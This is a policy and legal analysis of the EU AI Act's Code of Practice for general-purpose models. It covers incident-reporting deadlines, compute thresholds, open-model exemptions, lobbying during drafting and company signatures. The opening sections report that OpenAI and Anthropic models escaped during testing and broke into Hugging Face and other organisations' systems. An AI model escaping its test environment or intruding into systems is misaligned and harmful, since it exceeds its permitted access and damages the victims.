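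California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, so the largest American companies can't easily argue that such work is impractical. But the California law also helps Scannell's side, because it shows that lawmakers can write this duty plainly when they intend it. He told Euronews that the EU's law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests.

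### Which deadline would apply to the Hugging Face break-in

The five-day deadline fits the break-in best, because Measure 9.3 expressly includes cyberattacks. The two-day deadline would require a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That would be hard to show, even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, because a company can usually repair its systems after a break-in. If the agents also obtained personal data in breach of EU privacy law, the fifteen-day category might apply as well, but the report would still be due within five days.

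OpenAI's deadline for reporting would have run from when it learned that its models were involved. Suppose Hugging Face noticed an intruder on a Monday and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents that Thursday. OpenAI would have had to report by the following Tuesday, even if it didn't yet know exactly why the agents had acted as they did.

Whether OpenAI complied depends partly on when it learned of its models' role in the attack. Huxiu reports that, according to safety experts, OpenAI's team noticed abnormal communications during testing in May but let training continue. The five-day reporting period would not have started then, since the attack had not yet happened. The observations could matter more to an allegation that OpenAI assessed the risk badly, because they suggest the company had a warning.

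OpenAI told the Commission about the attack before the public learned of it, but it may not have done so within five days. An informal conversation might also lack much of what a first report must contain. The Code doesn't require the report to take a particular form, so OpenAI could argue that its early contacts were enough if they included the required information.

The status of the two models is also unclear. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which implies that Sol was already on sale. But Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the incidents happened before the companies placed the models on the EU market. If Sol was on sale in the EU and was involved in the attack, the Commission would have a good case without having to settle what the Act requires for unreleased models. If neither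 model was on sale there, OpenAI would have a stronger argument that it had no duty to report.

Whether the incident affected the EU also matters, at least for the Commission's argument about escaped models. Hugging Face is American but operates globally, and Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission was still asking about the effect on the EU in November.

Anthropic's case raises similar questions and is more complicated because its model entered three organisations' systems. Measure 9.3 lets a signatory include similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, but the deadline for the first one still applies. Anthropic would therefore have had five days to report after learning of its model's first break-in, unless it learned of all three at once.

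Even if either company missed the five-day deadline, it wouldn't automatically have broken the law. The Act, which the Commission enforces, requires companies to report "without undue delay", though a signatory would struggle to explain why a deadline it had accepted was too short. Enforcement is also difficult because the incidents took place before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. However, the duty to report already applied to models released since August 2025, and if the incidents were still unresolved when those powers began, the companies still owed updates.

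On 6 December 2026, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. To investigate late reporting, the Commission would need firm dates and would have to establish which models were on the market. It could rely more on the companies' records of what they knew before the attacks if it investigated poor risk assessment, but it would still have to show that the Act covered that stage of their work.

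## Which models and companies the obligations cover

A company owes these duties only if its model counts as general-purpose and the company counts as the model's provider. The AI Act defines both terms but gives a figure only for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, add the other figures in the table. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

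| Question | Usual test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | Training took more than 10^23 operations, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Duties under Article 53 |
| Does it carry systemic risk? | Training took more than 10^25 operations | Duties under Article 55 as well |
| Has a company that modified it become a provider? | The modification took more than a third of the original training computation | Duties for the modified model |

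The obligations may apply even to a model that a company never sells, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

### Counting the computation

Developers typically use about 10^23 operations to train a model with one billion parameters. This figure is only a guide to which models the rules cover. A chess program trained with more operations is not covered because it does only one job, but an unusually versatile model trained with fewer is.

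In its *GPAI Consultation* response, the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe objected to using computation as the only test, since the Act lists several criteria for designating models with systemic risk. The Commission wanted a test that small developers could easily apply. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepted computation as the most practical measure for now but favoured testing capabilities directly.

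For many language models, a developer can estimate the number of operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The six covers roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

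This puts the model above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error, but even an estimate 30% lower would be about 1.3 × 10^25.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many newer models use only some. A model with 200 billion parameters that used only 20 billion for each token would need roughly a tenth as much computation to train as a dense model of the same size, and would fall well below the threshold.

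Providers must also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. This can determine whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. If its developer had a 400-billion-parameter model write five trillion of those tokens, that would add about 4 × 10^24 and bring the total to just over 10^25. Publishing the synthetic data would bring the total back below the threshold.

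The industry paper recommended that the Commission drop this rule because developers can't easily trace which synthetic data end up in the final training set. The Commission's approach avoids much of that problem by counting rejected samples too. But in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another, the computation used to train the original doesn't count toward the new model's total. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a much larger one while its own total stays far lower.

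### Contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the 10^25 threshold. Because companies plan their computing needs in advance, they may have to give notice before training begins.

With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The most direct argument is that the model can't match the most advanced ones, which the provider has to support with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exception, because a model that needs them still poses the risk.

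The standard for "most advanced" rises as AI improves, so a developer whose argument fails for the 200-billion-parameter model might succeed with a similar model two years later. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the argument would be easier to make for a model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with ten times as much.

In their statement on the final Code, reproduced by Zacherl, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety groups asked for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. The guidelines explain what evidence to provide but set no deadline for the Commission's decision. The provider's duties continue until the Commission decides, so it may have to finish most of the safety work before learning that the work wasn't required. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the relevant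 facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only if it has new reasons.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A software company might fine-tune the 200-billion-parameter model, which means training it further on the company's own material. The limit is a third of the original computation, or 6 × 10^24 operations. By the same formula, the company would have to train the model on five trillion tokens to reach that limit. Training it on one billion tokens of legal documents would take about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the limit, so the company would remain a downstream provider.

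The company may not know how much computation the original developer used, since the Code's documentation form doesn't give customers that figure. If the company can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company would reach this limit by training on about 2.8 trillion tokens, which is still far more than most businesses have.

If the company did exceed the limit, its documentation, copyright policy and training-content summary would need to cover only the modification. But the company would also have to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level.

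The one-third limit spares ordinary businesses a lot of work, but computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Someone can weaken a model's safety training with far less than a third of the original computation. The European Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the AI Office could argue that a small but dangerous change makes the modifier a provider. The modifier could reply that, according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers "specifically" above the one-third limit.

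The original developer probably has to plan for modifications below the one-third limit. The Commission justifies that limit partly by saying that the developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will alter systemic risk. This implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including attempts to remove safeguards.

A business can also become a provider without modifying a model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but a business builds it into a product sold there, the Commission treats that business as the model's provider. For a model with systemic risk, a firm selling recruitment software could then have to run safety tests without the information or staff to do so.

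### Whether to raise the threshold for systemic risk

The chairs of the safety groups wrote their chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding tests based on capabilities.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, has identified 33 published models that probably used at least 10^25 operations and 22 more that might have. Its list ends with models from mid-2025, so the number is higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

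The number of companies has grown less than these figures suggest. The 33 models came from twelve developers, which is within the chairs' range, and some of those developers may not offer their models in the EU. Still, each additional model can require its own assessment and Model Report. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

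The industry paper proposed raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure California uses in SB 53. The table shows how that would affect five models, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is especially uncertain, and the true figure could be on either side of 10^26.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
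| Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Probably |
| xAI's Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* estimates that Mistral, the leading French developer, was still below 10^26 in July 2026, so raising the threshold to that level could free it from the safety duties. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, also supports revising the threshold, which suggests that protecting local industry isn't the only reason to revise it.

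The main argument against a higher threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) says that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) undermine the threshold. Cohere, itself a developer, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more computation doesn't necessarily mean more risk. If that is true, a model trained with less computation isn't necessarily safe.

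This is a good reason not to rely on computation alone, but a weaker reason to keep the threshold at 10^25. A distilled model with dangerous abilities could already fall below the current threshold, and the AI Office would have to find and designate it. If its staff are busy with reports on dozens of models no longer near the frontier, they will have less time to look for such distilled models. The Act's definition also supports the chairs' position, because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

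Raising the threshold once wouldn't solve the problem for long. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that the computation used in training was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

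A higher threshold would also have a drawback, since companies whose models fell below it would no longer have to notify the Commission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* suggests using computation as one of several triggers for a closer look at what a model can do. The Commission could apply that idea by keeping the duty to notify at 10^25 and quickly exempting models from the full safety chapter if test results put them well behind the frontier. It would still hear about every model above the threshold, but it would have to decide cases much faster than it promises in the guidelines.

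The Commission must adjust the threshold when technological change requires it, and can do so without a full revision of the Act. In July 2025 it planned to brief the member states on an update that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but ranked the wider criteria for systemic risk lower. The Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

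### Open models

Article 53(2) frees providers of open models from the two documentation duties, and a similar exemption frees those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Under the guidelines, a model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence.

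The industry paper argued that licences restricting how people use a model, such as Llama 4's and the RAIL family of "responsible AI" licences, aren't open source. But the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. This could help a developer that wants to prohibit weapons research, for example, although the guidelines elsewhere require a licence to permit use with almost no restrictions.

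Developers also disagreed with the Commission about how providers may make money from exempt models. The industry paper proposed that the exemption cover any business the licence permits, including paid hosting. The Commission lets a provider sell optional support or extra features if the model itself remains free, but a provider that offers the model only through its own paid or advertising-funded platform does not qualify. The Commission also treats collecting users' personal data as a form of payment, unless the data are used only to keep the model secure. These conditions are reasonable for an exemption meant to reward openness, though a small developer may need legal advice to be sure it qualifies.

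A provider loses the exemption if its model carries systemic risk. Llama 3.1-405B, for instance, is above the current threshold even though anyone can download it. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk for this model and many other large open ones, so the dispute over the threshold matters as much to open-model developers as to Mistral.

Open-model developers can argue that outsiders can inspect their models, and they can repeat their objections about continuing control and the lack of established tests. These are good arguments for adapting the duties, but not for a complete exemption. Publishing a model's parameters lets others study it but also lets them remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Careful testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

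The Code adapts one duty to open release. Signatories must protect a model's parameters against theft only until they publish them.

### Relief for smaller companies

According to Zacherl's copy of the Code's safety chapter, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" may put less detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". EU definitions generally limit the first group to 250 staff and the second to 750, with further caps on turnover or assets.

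These limits don't measure how dangerous a company's model is. A well-funded laboratory with 200 researchers and little revenue could count as a small company while training one of the world's most capable models. The loophole is narrow, though, because the company must still test the model, limit its risks and protect it. If it could afford the training, it would also struggle to blame a thin report on lack of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and Anthropic's chief executive put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

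The relief is too small for a company that really is short of staff, because a shorter report saves little compared with the cost of testing and security. The Code's recitals encourage signatories to share test methods and infrastructure, which would help more, but don't oblige large developers to share anything with a start-up.

Newcomers may get more help from how the Commission enforces the rules. It has promised "particular consideration" to providers that had no model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025, so that they can release one without undue delay. The promise could give a start-up some leeway while it develops its testing, but it doesn't specify which duties can wait or for how long.

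## Whether developers had too much influence over the drafts

Developers gained from several of the changes between drafts, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blame this on privileged access. Official documents confirm that developers had more access to the Code's drafters than anyone else. It is harder to show that they used this access to change the wording, because that requires evidence linking a particular request to a particular edit.

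### How the drafting worked

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set out the drafting procedure. Participants joined a plenary that met only online, and chose one or more of its four working groups. The chairs wrote the first draft after a public consultation. In each of the three rounds that followed, participants could comment at working group meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs then used the comments to revise the text.

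Providers were also to have separate workshops with the chairs in every round. The AI Office justified this by calling providers the Code's "main addressees". Article 56 of the AI Act partly supports this reasoning, since it lets the Office invite all providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, industry and academics "may support the process". The Office promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants.

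The first workshop took place in October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would ask guiding questions under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker.

In the second round, the chairs published their draft on 19 December 2024 and asked for written comments by 15 January. The comment period was longer than the promised two weeks, but it included Christmas and New Year. The European Commission scheduled five working group meetings for 13 to 17 January, so a non-profit with one person working on the Code had a meeting every day and a written deadline on the Wednesday. Providers had their workshops the following week, by which time they knew what others had said in the meetings.

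Civil society and downstream businesses had no workshops of their own at that stage. The chairs announced plans for some when they published the third draft in March 2025, shortly before providers' fourth round of workshops.

### What the critics counted

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on insider interviews and confidential lobby papers. It reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the invitation list for the provider workshops, while about 350 organisations had no access to them.

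In the meetings open to everyone, participants had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that let others upvote them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though insiders said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before the Office had shared the document under discussion.

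Insiders also said the Office never distributed the promised minutes of the provider workshops. The European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and didn't get one, so its secretary general wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up to find allies.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and some of its sources are anonymous. A list of invitations also doesn't show who attended or what they asked for. The invited companies didn't all want the same thing. Hugging Face, one of them, had supported fuller disclosure of training data than the Commission eventually required. But the Commission's own announcements confirm that providers had separate workshops from the start, while others got them only in the last round.

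Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the non-profit The Future Society, made a more serious allegation that June in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. The public saw no new draft between March and July, so these companies could have objected to wording that their critics had no chance to defend. The article doesn't identify any change that resulted.

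### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The Commission hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and received a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS's paying members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

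In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet (2025) reported that the two campaign groups would complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected the contractors under its own tender terms, which excluded conflicting interests. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups also said the Commission had not responded to them.

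Business ties alone don't prove a conflict of interest, as Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators. The consultants' tasks matter more. Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and collected questions, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Someone summarising comments can leave out an awkward objection, so people without clients among the providers should have handled them. There is no public evidence that the consultants distorted anything.

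The complaint may have gone no further. In spring 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described three ongoing inquiries into AI, none of which concerned the consultants (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

One complaint did concern the Code. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, objected that the Code lets providers leave out energy figures they lack, although the Act requires them (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission told him it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission to justify that position (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

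Lagodinsky's complaint is about the code's content, but the Commission's answer is also relevant to access to the chairs. If the Commission couldn't correct individual measures, anyone who disliked one had to persuade the chairs before they finished the code, which made time with them more valuable.

### Leaving or staying

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process on 2 April 2025, citing "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence" (Agence Europe, *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*). Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the third draft contained no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

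Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the authorities "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might lower even the minimum requirements.

Rightsholders also kept up pressure from outside. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Commissioner Virkkunen of a "rushed procedure". Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* that a coalition of publishers, film producers, record companies and journalists had declared that "no code would be better" than the third draft. In July, a creators' coalition that included the European Federation of Journalists said the outcome favoured the major AI providers.

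These groups disliked the text, which may have affected their view of how the chairs produced it. The human rights organisation WITNESS, by contrast, called the final Code "robust" but still asked the Commission to let civil society participate equally in future.

### How the Commission and the industry replied

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants could engage "through the same channels". His claim about the channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own documents, which offered providers workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation".

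A better defence of the arrangement is that providers have to carry out the measures and know things outsiders can't, such as how long a test takes or which records a training run produces. A voluntary code also achieves little if nobody signs it. One civil society representative admitted that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act didn't oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

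These are good reasons to hold technical talks with providers, but they don't explain why other participants didn't receive the minutes, or why civil society got its own workshop so late that, as one participant recalled, the organisers would allow only minor changes.

Because the Code needed signatures, companies could also threaten not to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could give the Code general validity in the EU without the companies' consent. The Commission did have that legal power, but rejecting the text and writing common rules would have been difficult in the few weeks left before the duties began in August 2025.

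Industry also complained about the process. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google objected that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but the chairs didn't decide by majority. European digital associations objected to the content, complaining of an "additional administrative burden", according to Agence Europe.

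Developers also lost on points they cared about, including harmful manipulation and outside testing. A Google executive had said in February that the requirements on outside testing and copyright went too far. Dawn reported in July that some US and European technology companies also wanted the EU to slow down the law itself, and that the Commission refused.

### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the Mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form. A source quoted in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) said the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome in the letter. The US government also offered EU officials access to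 its technology experts.

At least one company had sought help from the US government. In February, Meta's Joel Kaplan called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said the company would make sure the administration understood "what we experience".

The letter came a month after the third draft, so it can't have caused that draft's weaker wording, but earlier American criticism might have. Vice President Vance had attacked European technology rules in Paris in February. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, saw US pressure as a factor and told Fortune (2025) that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

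After the letter, the chairs made several measures stricter, including those on infringing output and on searching for risks to fundamental rights. These changes are evidence against the view that the US government dictated the final text. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody can know what the chairs would have written without the pressure.

### Which changes can be traced to a request

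Evidence that someone influenced the wording should show that they asked for a specific change, that a later draft included it, and that no other explanation is equally good. The table applies these three conditions to four changes that helped developers and one that didn't.

| Change | Who had asked for it | Other explanation | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination leaves the compulsory risk list | Google and Microsoft | The chairs' reading of the Act | Fairly strong |
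| Checks on third-party datasets weaken, then disappear | Google and Microsoft | The burden on small developers | Fairly strong |
| Narrower promise on lawful access | Google and Microsoft | COMMUNIA also objected to the old wording | Moderate |
| Numerical targets disappear | No identified request | The chairs had called them preliminary | Weak |
| Outside testing unless a search of about four weeks finds no evaluator | Soder and Oueslati | The chairs may have had the same idea | Moderate |

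The campaign groups' main evidence is the change in how the code treats discrimination. In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft had argued in identical wording that discrimination should become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The matching sentences show that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source. Whether the chairs took the idea from them is unproven, because it is not known if or how the request reached the chairs.

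The due diligence checks on other people's datasets may be better evidence of developers' influence, although they have received less attention. The companies complained in their papers that the second draft's copyright measures, including these checks, would "reverse the burden of proof". The chairs then weakened the dataset measure and finally dropped it, against COMMUNIA's wishes. One non-profit representative told the investigators that industry resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

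Other groups can claim some influence by the same test. The proposal on outside evaluators is one example, and the firmer promise COMMUNIA got on some machine-readable opt-outs is another. Benifei and other former negotiators of the Act met AI Office staff on the day they sent their letter about fundamental rights, and he came away believing "the issues we raised have been considered". The final text later moved partly in their direction. The case for developer influence is therefore strongest for the third draft and more mixed for the final text.

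The Commission has better evidence in its files, which a researcher requested in December 2025 through AsktheEU, a website for access-to-documents requests. The correspondence mentions 354 feedback forms on the first draft, at least 379 on the second and 265 on the third, as well as minutes of five workshops. By the researcher's count, the Commission took about 39 working days to give a substantive answer, in which it proposed limiting the request to 15 documents. It later sent several batches of documents.

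A researcher could match the forms against successive drafts to calculate how often the chairs adopted requests from developers and from everyone else. A higher adoption rate would not necessarily mean more influence, since a company that gets forty of the fifty small edits it requests may gain less than one that gets a single important measure removed. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the months after March 2025, when the alleged private meetings took place, because participants had already sent in their last comments.

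## Signing, refusing and enforcing the Code

Developers of general-purpose AI models must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Signing changes how they show that they comply. Most large Western developers signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to question signatories and non-signatories, test their models and penalise them.

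### Whether signing gives a presumption of conformity

Many accounts of the Code say that signatories get a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, this means that authorities must treat a product as lawful if it follows a recognised standard, unless they can show otherwise. A signatory with that protection could answer most questions about its compliance by pointing to the Code, and the AI Office would have to prove it wrong.

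The wording of Article 55(2), in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, doesn't support this. Its effect on providers of models with systemic risk depends on what they follow:

- **A code of practice:** they "may rely on" it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.
- **A harmonised standard:** following it "grants providers the presumption of conformity" for the duties it covers.
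- **Neither:** they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity. Lawmakers mentioned codes in the sentence just before and could easily have included them. Recital 117, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, makes the same distinction, and Article 53 has a matching paragraph on the duties of all providers. The Code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, which fits this reading. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, no provider has the presumption.

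Signing the Code still helps a company. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate, and the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that don't sign. The Commission would also have trouble fining a company for following a measure it had endorsed. This protection is strongest where the Code gives a precise instruction, such as a reporting deadline, and weak where the company has to use its judgement, such as in setting the safety margin for a risk tier, because the AI Office can endorse the measure and still dispute the judgement.

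The Commission can fine a provider only for infringing the Act, failing to comply with the Commission's requests or refusing it access to a model, so breaking a promise in the Code is not in itself punishable. Suppose two companies test a new model's hacking skills using only their own staff, and only one of them has signed the Code. Unless an exception applies, the signatory has broken its promise to use outside evaluators and can't cite the Code as evidence on that point. It has to argue that internal tests satisfy Article 55, just as the other company does. The signatory is in a slightly worse position, because the AI Office can ask why it once accepted that outside tests were necessary. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, but the article doesn't specify whether a broken commitment should increase the fine.

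### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026 the Commission could have given the Code more legal force. The old Article 56(6), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act didn't define. Nemitz and Oueslati understood it as a way to extend the Code to companies that hadn't agreed to it. A narrower reading is that every member state would have had to recognise the Code as a valid way to comply.

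The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), removed the power before the Commission used it. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. It must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, but the Board no longer makes the assessment jointly with the AI Office, so member states have lost some formal influence.

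Developers gain a little, because the Commission can no longer give the current Code general validity. It can still write common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, since the Omnibus did not change that part of Article 56. But it would first have to reverse its finding that the Code is adequate.

The amendment also left Article 55(2) referring to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the Act no longer contains a procedure for approving one. "Approved" most likely means that the Commission has found the code adequate. A lawyer could argue instead that signatories must prove compliance by other means, as non-signatories must, but that would make it pointless to let providers rely on codes.

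### Who signed, who refused and why

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including large American developers, Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and several smaller European firms. xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is absent, as are the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Chinese developers have attracted less attention than Meta but are in the same legal position if they offer their models in the EU.

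Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He objected to legal uncertainties for developers and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but didn't name the measures. He predicted that the rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

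xAI praised the part of the Code that promotes safety. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". Its partial signature is consistent with that view, but gives it less freedom than it might seem to. The Commission still expects xAI to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. The concern about approvals is the weakest, since the AI Office doesn't approve models before release.

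Anthropic was more positive, saying that the Code "advances the principles of transparency, safety, and accountability". It already had a safety framework, and rules that bind its competitors make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic stood to benefit from the Code, as Meta did from lighter rules, but that doesn't make Anthropic's support insincere or Meta's legal objections wrong.

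Signing also gives companies a say in how the Code is applied. Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. A company that refuses to sign misses out on this regular contact with its regulator. Civil society groups that objected to the separate workshops for providers may have similar concerns about the taskforce.

Signing the Code might also affect users outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports two opposing views. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories will follow the Code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself, which is expensive to customise for each market. Christoph (2026) replies that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Christoph's argument fits the documentation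 rules, but Iradukunda's fits the safety chapter better, because a company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has little reason to sell a less safe version elsewhere.

### Whether the Code goes beyond the Act

Kaplan's claim is easier to test one duty at a time, so the table sorts some of the Code's most demanding measures by how closely they follow the Act.

| Duty in the Code | Nearest basis in the Act | Assessment |
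|---|---|---|
| Comply with machine-readable opt-outs | Article 53(1)(c) requires this | In the text |
| Test models with state-of-the-art methods | Article 55(1)(a) requires this | In the text |
| Protect the model against theft | Article 55(1)(d) requires "adequate" cybersecurity | In the text, with details inferred |
| Write a Framework and assign responsibility for risks | Duty to assess and mitigate risks | Inferred |
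| Withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable | Duty to mitigate risks | Inferred |
| Report incidents within 2 to 15 days | Duty to report "without undue delay" | Inferred |
| Prevent output that infringes copyright | Duty to have a copyright policy | Inferred |
| Send a Model Report by the day of release | Duty to provide documentation on request | Contents inferred, timing added |
| Use outside evaluators before release | Recital 114 allows internal or external testing | Added |
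| Give researchers free access and legal protection | None | Added |
| Answer copyright complaints | None | Added |

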